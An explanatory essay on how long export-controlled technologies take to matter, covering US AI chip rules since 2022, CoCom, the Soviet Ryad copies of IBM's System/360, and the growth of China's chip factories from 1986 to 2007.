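# How long export-controlled technologies take to matter once an older generation is available

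## What do export controls hold back, and what counts as a lag?

An export control is a law that bars companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain buyers abroad unless their government agrees. Outside the arms trade, most controls fall on dual-use technology, meaning goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and chipmaking machines. A state that leads in such a technology usually withholds only the newest generation and lets older ones be exported, though it also loses some to smuggling and resale. Governments have tried this, with varying strictness, for textile machinery in the industrial revolution, computers in the Cold War and, since 2022, the chips used to train large AI models.

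The policy rests on an assumption about how long a rival needs to get anything important out of an older generation. Selling that generation does the leader little harm if the rival needs ten years, but may give away most of the lead if the rival needs only one. The historical record contains many figures that seem to give this time, but they often measure different things.

### Licences, lists and thresholds

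The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods. It publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter who wants to ship one to a restricted destination applies for a licence. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy officials apply. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, applications to send advanced chips to China have faced a "presumption of denial" since 2022, so officials refuse them unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overcome it. Under case-by-case review, officials start without that presumption.

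BIS also controls exports to specific foreign companies and people, which it puts on its Entity List if it considers their activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need licences to supply them, but BIS sometimes approves large volumes of trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites a report that BIS approved over $100 billion of exports to the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei and chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. A listed company can also free part of its business from these controls by selling it. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed licensing foreign technology.

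For goods that improve quickly, the control list needs a numerical threshold, because what counts as "a fast computer" changes every year. BIS long scored computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) reports that an interagency group had concluded this formula no longer worked, because it could not separate machines built from cheap, widely sold microprocessors from the specially built vector computers that mattered more for security. Ordinary computers had become fast enough to exceed the threshold. Makers can also design new products to fall just below a threshold, as the US chip company Nvidia later did.

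Even a good threshold can't control how a buyer uses the technology. The same kind of chip can be used for medical diagnosis and for modelling nuclear explosions, according to GAO. An exporter mainly knows what the buyer declares. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machining equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how the paperwork disguised the equipment. The Norwegian trade ministry had recorded the items as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry had registered the machines as older models outside the control list.

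Foreign availability refers to whether a buyer refused by one country can get an equivalent item from another. If so, the exporter loses a sale and the control barely hinders the buyer.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western countries addressed foreign availability through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France, and West Germany, Japan and others joined within four years. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to enforce its rules. *Technology and East-West Trade*, written in 1979, describes it in the chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* as an informal agreement to follow rules that the members adopted unanimously.

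A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist state asked its government for an exception, and the government took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could veto it. Even so, CoCom allowed some trade in the goods it controlled. Its industrial list had one part for items that members would not sell without an exception, another for items they could sell in limited quantities, and a third for items they could sell if they watched the end use and reported the sale. The embargo part grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952 and had shrunk to 149 by 1976. Over the decade to 1977, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million to $214 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. The United States, reputedly the strictest member, filed about half the requests in the 1970s, probably because its companies led in computers.

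CoCom ended in 1994. Its voluntary successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has been in force since 1996 and has 42 members. The members coordinate their control lists, but each government decides on its own licences and none can veto another's sale. A country that wants to restrict something several others make must therefore persuade them one at a time or claim legal jurisdiction over their products. The United States has done both with chips. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment, and it widened its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

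### Nodes, accelerators and training compute

A technology generation is one recognised step in a product line. In chip manufacturing, each generation is called a node and is named after a length. That length once described the smallest important features on the chip. For modern nodes it is only a label, though a smaller number still means a newer process. The most advanced node was 65 nanometres in 2005, and 3-nanometre production began in 2022.

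Factories print those features by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and etching then cuts the circuit. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose shorter wavelength draws finer lines in a single exposure. A factory without EUV can print some of these finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, but this costs more and creates more chances of a defect. A newer generation of chip can therefore be made with an older generation of tools.

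An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the parallel arithmetic for training and running neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from Nvidia, whose recent generations are Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Memory has become the tighter constraint. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic speed on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

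Since October 2023, US rules have measured accelerators by total processing performance, or TPP: a chip's peak number of dense operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The formal definition is

TPP = 2 × MAC-TOPS × bit length

where MAC-TOPS counts multiply-and-add steps in trillions per second, and each step counts as two operations. The example chip does 500 trillion such steps, and 2 × 500 × 8 gives 8,000 again. "Dense" means that the chip earns no credit for skipping zeros. If it handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts, so a maker gains nothing by quoting a convenient one; a chip that runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers still scores 500 × 16 = 8,000.

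Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A US rule of January 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, the example chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many. 10,000 of them would need 116 days, as would 40,000 chips a quarter as fast. Real runs take longer because no cluster sustains its peak speed, and a larger number of slower chips uses more power and has to pass more data between chips. Still, a buyer can at least partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, which is not true of most older dual-use goods.

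### The US chip rules since October 2022

The current controls date from October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and items for supercomputers in China. The White House had just announced that it would seek as large a lead as possible in such technologies, rather than try to stay a couple of generations ahead as before. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on what became the TPP scale and had a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the same processor but slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, so they were legal to sell.

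A year later BIS rewrote the test in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the new version restricted both chips. It added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7. Its TPP is well below the 4,800 threshold, but it still needs a licence because the rule also restricts chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had far less computing power than the flagship H100 but kept fast memory. In December 2024 BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself.

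From 2025 the US both tightened and loosened its controls. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that spring, then approved sales in the summer on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for the stronger H200, a Hopper chip two generations behind Rubin.

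The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that this service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre offering Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Twelve million TPP is the peak output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips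 Abroad* (2026). This threshold applies to the chips' combined performance, whereas earlier thresholds applied to each chip separately.

### Four ways to count a lag

In a hypothetical example, a leader releases a new AI chip in year 0 and starts making it in volume. In year 1 the leader allows exports, and a follower buys several thousand of the chips. In year 3 the follower's engineers use them to train a model close to the best in the world. Laboratories elsewhere also keep using the chip, and the last frontier model trained on it appears in year 5. The follower's own factories begin volume production of an equivalent in year 8. In year 11 that is still the best chip they can make, and the leader is several generations ahead.

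How far behind is the follower?

| Quantity | Definition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution lag | Time from the follower's access to an older-generation item to its first near-frontier result that depended on it | 2 years |
| Frontier lifespan | Time from an AI chip's release to the last frontier model known to have been trained on it | 5 years |
| Replication lag | Time from the leader's first volume production of a generation to the follower's own volume production of an equivalent | 8 years |
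| Frontier gap (in year 11) | Number of years since the leader stood where the follower stands now | 11 years |

All four answers are correct, so people can cite different lags for the same country and the same chip. An official who wants to keep selling old chips can say that the follower is eleven years behind, while a critic can reply that it needed only two years to do something important with them.

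The frontier gap is the figure used most often in public argument, but it is also the least stable, because it depends on the date and on what is being compared. In year 7, before the follower's factories could match the chip, the gap might have been larger or smaller, depending on what they were making then. The follower's AI models might trail by a year or two throughout, since it trains them on imported hardware. Replication lag is steadier, but it measures manufacturing, and a country that can buy a chip may not need to make it. Frontier lifespan does not involve a follower. It puts a rough limit on how long a chip is worth withholding to restrict frontier training, though a chip past that limit may still be very useful for other work.

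Contribution lag comes closest to what a licensing officer needs to know, but it is the hardest to observe because someone has to show that the result depended on the older item.

The same gap can seem larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in performance or in years. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to China. Under the rules of January 2025, the American chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the export chip, and exports were held to a level the frontier had passed in 2020, about five years earlier. After Washington agreed to H200 exports, the American chip had 3.54 times the TPP, and exports were held to a level the frontier had passed in 2024.

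### Problems in the record

Dates of first production can make a lag look shorter than it is. If the follower's laboratory had made ten working copies of the chip in year 4, newspapers would have reported that it had caught up, and a careless table would give a replication lag of four years instead of eight. Huawei's Ascend 910C is a real example of a respectable chip in short supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the H200 only marginally more powerful, but they cite an estimate that puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025. Official data would help, and the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2025 that Congress might order BIS to report on whether Chinese companies can make advanced chips at consistent quality and scale.

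A more serious distortion arises because a replication lag can be measured only for countries that replicated the technology. Suppose ten countries are refused a technology, and four of them manage to produce it after 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average recorded lag is nine years. If the other six still have nothing after twenty years, the average over all ten is at least 15.6 years, and the median is more than twenty. Studies that include only the countries that caught up therefore make controls look weaker than they were. Contribution lags may have the opposite bias, because a weapons laboratory that makes good use of an old computer has no reason to publish the fact, so its contribution may be recorded years late or not at all.

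Many of the numbers also come from people with a stake in them. An intelligence agency that warned against a sale has some reason to find that the sale did harm, and a company that wants the next licence has some reason to find that it did not. Vendors' figures can also exaggerate how fast the frontier moves. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion operations a second to 20,000 trillion. But the first figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the second is for 4-bit numbers and counts skipped zeros, which doubles the nominal speed. Without that doubling, and with operations weighted by bit length as in TPP, the gain is about 130-fold. Measuring a follower against the advertised figure would therefore make it seem much further behind than it is.

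Checking is difficult because CoCom never published the decisions of its list reviews. Outsiders had to reconstruct the lists from national regulations and private interviews.

The deepest difficulty is that even perfect data would not show the gap that would have existed without controls. If a follower took eight years to replicate a chip under embargo, it might have taken six without one, in which case the embargo delayed it by two years. It might also have taken ten, because cheap imports would have removed the reason to build factories, in which case the embargo sped it up by two. The effect on China is disputed. Some critics hold that controls push the country to develop its own technology, and others answer that Beijing was already set on self-reliance; its national chip policy dates from 2014, well before the main restrictions. The figures of 23.6 and 3.54 do not settle the dispute,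 since Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls are effective and that no outside supplier sells a comparable chip. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, but later in the same essay they call its results mixed. It is hard to reach a firmer conclusion without knowing how Soviet computing would have developed in an open market.

Historians can partly estimate a control's effect by comparing the same country before and after the control, or a controlled technology with an uncontrolled one. But governments choose to control the technologies in which their lead is largest and which their rivals want most. A large lead lengthens the lag and a determined rival shortens it, with or without a control, so these comparisons wrongly attribute both effects to the control.

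## How far behind did Soviet computers stay under Western controls?

The Soviet Union developed its computer industry under CoCom's embargo and at first stayed fairly close to the West. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, and in 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series. The gap then grew, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). An American company released the first large commercial transistor computer in 1958, while the M-220, a transistorised version of the most important Soviet machine of the period, appeared only in late 1964. The gap in production was even larger. IBM, the US company that dominated the market, built over 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-220 and its predecessor in about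 fifteen years.

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Customers who outgrew one model could move to a larger one without rewriting their software. Soviet users had many incompatible machines and often modified them, so even two owners of the same model could not always share programs. Soviet planners decided to reproduce System/360 with their East European allies, and called the result the Unified System, or Ryad ("series"). Most Ryad models had a fairly clear IBM counterpart, so replication lags can be counted directly. Contribution lags can't be counted this way, because no Ryad machine came near the frontier.

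### The choice of System/360

The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a pilot design for a family of compatible computers. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, project leader V. K. Levin writes that a commission decided in January 1967 that the machines should copy a foreign design closely enough to run its software. Levin's team had six months, used System/360 as its guide and finished in the summer. At the end of the year, the government used the team's design as the basis for a directive on the computer industry.

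Officials still disagreed about which foreign design to adopt. Until the end of 1969 they explored licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, whose computers resembled IBM's and cost less, but they did not get the foreign currency in time. IBM also had by far the most complete documentation, because it served customers all over the world, and Soviet bookshops already sold translations of some of its manuals. The government settled on System/360 at the end of that year.

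Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, gives the same official date but reports that a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to build such a family about five years earlier. If the official date is right, the government made its final choice nearly five years into the seven between IBM's first deliveries in 1965 and the start of Ryad production in 1972. Engineers were already at work by then, so the indecision delayed production by less than five years. Levin attributes the indecision mostly to domestic causes. He says each factory director was committed to his own existing computer and the ministries took a long time to agree, but he also mentions unstable political relations with the West.

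### What the bloc obtained

Levin's team concluded that it could not go further without access to real IBM computers. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that the USSR secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and that East Germany secretly obtained an IBM computer or its major components. East German engineers took theirs apart and measured it, then needed at least 7,000 person-years to develop production prototypes. Soviet engineers copied mainly the architecture (the instruction set and machine organisation) and designed the circuits around their own components.

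Much of the transfer was legal. Several bloc countries bought small and medium System/360s with their software, and Soviet owners of IBM systems could join SHARE, the users' group through which IBM customers exchanged programs. Hungary built the smallest Ryad under a French licence. The bloc also acquired, legally and illegally, machinery for most of the steps in chipmaking and whole plants for making printed-circuit boards. During the Carter administration, Time magazine quoted a specialist who believed that Moscow was buying single samples of the best Western computers it could get, to use as models for its own.

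N. C. Davis and Goodman, in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. A year later Goodman more carefully described it as a functional duplicate. It could run much of IBM's software, but its internal parts were different and couldn't be swapped with IBM's. The lags below are therefore for machines that did the same job as IBM's, often more slowly and less reliably.

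### Counting the lags

According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the first System/360 machines appeared in 1965, and their successors, the System/370 series, followed in 1970–71. The dates for the Soviet bloc's machines come from the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), and some are estimates. The later Ryads imitated the System/370 family as a whole, so their lags are measured from when that family first appeared.

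| Bloc computer | IBM counterpart | IBM date | Start of bloc production | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 360/30 | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| ES-1030 | 360/40 | 1965 | 1972 or 1974 | 7 or 9 years |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 360/50 | 1965 | 1974 | 9 years |
| ES-1050 | 360/65 | 1965 | 1976 | 11 years |
| ES-1035 | System/370 | 1970–71 | 1978 | 7–8 years |
| ES-1025, ES-1055, ES-1060 | System/370 | 1970–71 | 1979 | 8–9 years |
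| ES-1045 | System/370 | 1970–71 | 1980 | 9–10 years |
| ES-1065 | System/370 | 1970–71 | 1982 (forecast) | 11–12 years |

The lag was longer for bigger machines in both series. The ES-1030 has two dates because the CIA's reports disagree, and the earlier report has it in serial production by late 1972. Eleven years may be an underestimate for the ES-1050, since the CIA still saw no sign of series production in September 1977.

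The bloc produced only 40 Ryads in 1972, 206 in 1973 and 559 in 1974. If volume production means several hundred machines a year, the lag behind System/360 was nine years rather than seven. Total output for 1971–75 was about 1,700, although a Soviet planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000.

The System/370 copies also lacked some of System/370's new features. The CIA considered virtual memory the most important of these. It lets a program treat disc storage as if it were part of the computer's main memory. Soviet models delivered to customers in late 1979 did not have it. They also still stored data in magnetic cores, which IBM had begun to replace with chips in 1971. The CIA did not expect Soviet machines with chip memory until late 1980, which would be a lag of about nine years. East Germany's ES-1055 had chip memory a year earlier.

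### Contemporary estimates

In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. In 1977 it had said about ten. The 1977 report came from a different office, where economists assessed Soviet computing as a whole, including tape drives they considered ten years out of date. They also wrote that Ryad production began nearly ten years after that of comparable Western equipment. That equipment can't be System/360, which IBM had not yet announced ten years before Ryad production began in late 1972. Seven years fits the first small machines better, and ten is closer for the large ones and the equipment attached to them.

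*Time* reported that Western experts put Soviet computing three to ten years behind, depending on the branch, and added that the gap was not closing. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, put the average Soviet lag at about 5 to 10 years for most types of dual-use technology. The Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) gave a lag of "at least 5 to 10 years" in most key areas.

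The two Academies reports also reproduce Defense Department ratings of 20 military-related technologies. The United States led in 13 of them in 1986 and 15 in 1990, including computers and microelectronics both times. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the department changed the categories between the two years. It dropped nuclear warheads, where it had rated the two countries equal, and split materials into aerospace and armour. A lag in components also did not lead directly to worse weapons. The 1987 panel noted that Soviet equipment in the field was often as modern as the West's, partly because Western military hardware used older electronics than those sold commercially in the West.

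### Why having the machines helped so little

The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad developers more than studying IBM hardware had. Engineers can learn an architecture from manuals, but making millions of good chips depends heavily on know-how that they pick up on the production line and cannot get from a manual or a dismantled machine.

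Soviet engineers modelled the chips in the smaller Ryads on a Texas Instruments series, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. One transistor in the circuit tended to switch off too slowly, which American makers fixed by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories apparently lacked the precision for that, so the designers added another transistor to reach comparable speed. The CIA judged the underlying production process to be five to seven years behind the American one. Through 1973 few chips of any quality were available for Ryad, and the military had first pick.

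Western publications could also mislead Soviet designers. The ES-1050 used circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components. Western articles had praised multilayer boards, but American manufacturers had since lost enthusiasm because too many came out faulty. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the praise but didn't know about the manufacturing problems. Some ES-1050s were barely working long after they were installed.

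Levin writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that his colleagues aimed for 20,000 operations a second on the ES-1020 and 100,000 on the ES-1030. The CIA put the actual speeds at 15,000–17,000 and 60,000–70,000. The machines typically came with a quarter of the planned memory. Their peripherals, the devices that store data and move it in and out of the computer, were worse. Most Ryads used Bulgarian disc drives that held 7.25 megabytes or imported ones that held 30, while the planned System/370 copies needed at least 100.

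Western experts thought that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though IBM gave much of its software away. Programmers had to rewrite the lowest layer of code, which drives the circuits directly, because it was practically useless on Soviet chips that ran at different speeds. The system messages stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

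IBM brought out System/370 before Ryad entered serial production. The bloc had to finish copying IBM's older family, start on the new one and recover the cost of factories and training, which the CIA thought would take about seven years. The CIA therefore expected the Ryad models already in production or announced to dominate Soviet general-purpose computing past the mid-1980s. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary code built into the hardware, so the open documents that had helped the bloc most would cover less of the system over time.

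The CIA forecast that the lag would grow and that the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s in the late 1980s. That implies a gap of about fifteen years, though the forecast describes machines in use, which are older than those leaving the factory. Later Soviet history is consistent with the forecast that the lag would grow. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Victor Przhijalkovskiy writes that a computer took at least three years to design, by which time its main components were out of date. He adds that a type of large integrated circuit that IBM and its Japanese rivals already used in 1984 did not reach Soviet mass production until the end of the third Ryad series.

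### The Farewell papers

Soviet computers stayed behind despite a large effort to acquire Western technology. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal Soviet records of this effort. According to the National Academies, the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements from Soviet industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980, about half of those on the list. A requirement could be for a document or a piece of equipment. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the items acquired were subject to Western export controls. The two ministries that benefited most calculated that they had saved $800 million in research, or more than 100,000 person-years of work.

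The officials who compiled these figures had a reason to exaggerate, since they were reporting their own success. Even if the figures are roughly right, they don't clearly show how well the controls worked. The 70 per cent share shows that a great deal leaked, but also that the controls covered much of what Soviet industry wanted. Stealing usually yields fewer units than buying, and no help from the maker. The share was about the same in 1981–85, when Western rules were stricter, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

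The panel did not think the collection had reduced the West's lead overall. It regarded reverse engineering as generally unproductive for products such as dense chips, and noted that American companies needed considerable time to duplicate a product at their own foreign plants, even with access to every detail of the process. Machines that make other machines were an exception. A few precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally, could improve the output of a whole industry, as the Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment did for submarine propellers.

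### Controls or planning?

Goodman attributes most of the lag to Soviet choices. The leadership kept its computer industry apart from the American-dominated one and restricted its specialists' travel, while other industrial countries let American firms in and learned from them. It was also slow to recognize the uses of computers. Goodman believes the Soviet military could have had better transistor machines before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The planning system then made poor use of the computers it received. Planners judged a factory mainly by the number of processors it made, so it had little reason to look after customers. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its ES-1020 computer for three hours a day instead of the normal fifteen, in a room without air conditioning.

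Goodman's argument is stronger on how the Soviet Union used technology than on what it would have obtained in an open market. An embargo does not explain a lack of air conditioning, but it does restrict joint ventures and factory support. These provide the personal contact that, as Goodman stresses, transfers know-how far better than documents do.

Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis in history, argues that policies on both sides combined to widen the gap. In her account, the turning point came in 1967, when a Soviet resolution made foreign computers central to the country's plans and diverted resources from domestic research. Within months of that resolution, the United States also decided to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. This partial relaxation encouraged the Soviet Union to depend on technology that the United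 States could still restrict. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister who had helped to start the Ryad project, later said that of two paths "we chose the wrong one". The 1987 National Academies panel also thought that reliance on outdated Western equipment might have widened the lag, especially in computing.

Whether this is right depends on how well the Soviet Union would have done with its own designs, and the evidence is not encouraging. The Soviet-designed Ural family of 1965 was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing, and its factory probably made no more than 1,000 in at least seven years. The BESM-6 was much better, but Soviet industry built only a little over 150 in twelve years. Cappiello may also overstate how much the country gave up. The CIA estimated that Ryad made up less than 20 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975, although several of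 the other machines were also based on American designs.

*Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that a shortage of hard currency was the main obstacle to trade with communist countries, and that export controls were significant only in a few industries, including computers. In 1977 the CIA predicted that the bloc could not build its System/370 copies to specification before 1980 without a great deal of Western machinery and know-how. The Soviet versions did appear without their most important features. Effective controls on production equipment could explain this, but so could Soviet factories' poor use of the equipment they had.

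East Germany is the closest available comparison. It faced the same embargo and had a planned economy, but its engineers had closer contact with West German companies. Its ES-1040 was the most reliable Ryad and ran an IBM operating system without modification. But it entered production two years after the ES-1020, and by the end of 1975 output was only about 100 a year. Contact with the West seems to have improved the quality of the copy without bringing it into production sooner or increasing output. Soviet decisions probably account for most of the delay before 1972, while controls more plausibly explain part of the later weakness in chips and disc drives.

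## How did China's chip factories close the gap between 1986 and 2019?

The Soviet bloc obtained many Western machines but little help from the companies that made them. China, which CoCom had also embargoed, eventually got both. From the mid-1990s, foreign chipmakers built factories there, equipped them with imported tools and trained the staff. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that China had been 7 to 10 years behind the United States in chip manufacturing in 1986 and was two years behind or less by 2002.

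The gap widened before it closed. The two-year figure is for the newest factories, which were equipped to make much more advanced chips than most factories in China were making.

### Measuring the gap in generations

GAO conducted the study from February 2001 to January 2002. Its staff spoke to more than 170 people in universities, companies and governments, and analysed the Commerce Department's licensing data. In China they toured two chip factories and met managers from five of the other six new ones. Their information was recent and first-hand, but much of it came from people with an interest in the findings. Factory managers want customers to think their factories are advanced, and the American toolmakers on GAO's industry panels stood to gain from easier licensing.

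The comparison uses feature size, the width of the smallest details a factory can print, measured in microns (one micron is 1,000 nanometres). GAO counted each reduction of about 28 per cent as a new generation. That reduction shrinks a component's area to about 52 per cent of its previous size, so each generation fits roughly twice as many components in the same space.

The gap in generations is the number of 28 per cent cuts that would shrink the Chinese feature size to the American one:

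generations behind = ln(China ÷ US) ÷ −ln(0.72)

In 1999, for example, China's factories were at 0.35 micron and those in the United States were at 0.18. China was two generations behind, because one generation goes from 0.35 to 0.25 and the next goes from 0.25 to 0.18. GAO supplied the data up to 2002, and its update of the first study, *Export Controls* (2008), extended the series to 2007.

| Year | China (micron) | United States (micron) | Generations behind |
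|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| 1994 or 1995 | 3.00 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001 or 2002 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2003 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 2005 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 1.0 |
| 2007 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

Between 1986 and the mid-1990s, Chinese factories advanced by 1.6 generations while American ones advanced by 3.2. Over the next seven years or so, China advanced by 8.6 generations and the United States by 3.0. Nearly half of China's gain in those seven years came from a jump from 3.00 to 0.80 micron, which took two or three years.

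GAO treated two generations as three to four years. At that rate, the 1986 gap comes to 7 to 10 years, which matches the study's own figure, and the mid-1990s gap to 10 to 13 years. The conversion is rough, but the finding that the gap widened doesn't depend on it, because China's best factories in 1994 or 1995 were still printing features three times as wide as American factories had printed in 1986. The 2002 study described the gap as narrowing since 1986, while the 2008 update more accurately dated the rapid narrowing from 1994.

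### Who built the factories

No country gains four generations in three years by gradually improving its own process. China did it by acquiring new factories. GAO listed the eight newest major ones as of February 2002:

| Factory | Founded | Smallest feature (micron) | Main foreign partner | Chinese ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Semiconductor | 1988 | 0.6 | Philips (Netherlands) | 62% |
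| Shanghai Belling | 1988 | 0.8 | Alcatel (Belgium) | 64% |
| Shougang NEC | 1991 | 0.35 | NEC (Japan) | 51% |
| Motorola | 1996 | 0.25 | Motorola (US) | 0% |
| Shanghai Hua Hong NEC | 1996 | 0.35 | NEC (Japan) | 71% |
| Central Semiconductor | 1997 | 0.3 | CSMC (Hong Kong) | 49% |
| Grace | 2000 | 0.25 | International investors | 0% |
| SMIC | 2000 | 0.18 | International investors | 0% |

The three most advanced factories had no Chinese owners. Taiwanese managers ran both Grace and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), which later became China's leading chipmaker. GAO's series therefore measures what factories in China could do rather than what Chinese companies could have done alone. The majority-Chinese-owned factories could print nothing finer than 0.35 micron, which was three generations behind the American level.

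The foreign companies still added to China's own capability, because they brought the production know-how that Soviet engineers had lacked. They gave their Chinese employees advanced training and set up research centres. Chinese students also returned with American degrees in chipmaking. The government had made the industry a priority in its five-year plan for 1991–95 and attracted investors with free land and low taxes.

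Western controls were also loosening in these years. CoCom ended in 1994, close to the turning point in GAO's figures. The end of its embargo may have helped China catch up, but Beijing's new policy and the arrival of foreign investors came at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Buying the tools

China's own toolmakers could not supply a modern factory, so its new factories depended on imported tools. According to GAO, the United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking tools. The shared control list set its threshold at 0.50 micron, but American, Japanese and European authorities all licensed tools for China that were at least two generations more advanced.

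When the US government refused or delayed an export licence, the Chinese buyer often bought from another country instead. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC, a California company, for making the patterned masks used in lithography. The licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic of Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model. The department also refused to let Emcore of New Jersey sell a research institute in Hebei a machine for making specialised chips that can be used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron in Germany, and the US government could only protest to the German government.

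The United States refused few applications to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, it approved 65 per cent of those for equipment and 78 per cent of those for materials, and returned most of the others without a decision. Refusals made up about half a per cent of the nearly $1.6 billion of trade that officials reviewed. Approved licences usually carried conditions, such as a limit on the feature size the factory could produce or on the customers it could serve. However, in the previous five years US officials in China had not checked how anyone was using the licensed equipment.

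A limit on feature size is hard to enforce because engineers can make a tool print smaller features than it was designed for. GAO's experts said the equipment in the newest factories, designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron, could be tuned to print 0.18 to 0.13 micron, and even smaller in some cases. How small they can go depends on the process and the engineers' skill. Beyond some point, so many chips fail that each working one costs more to make.

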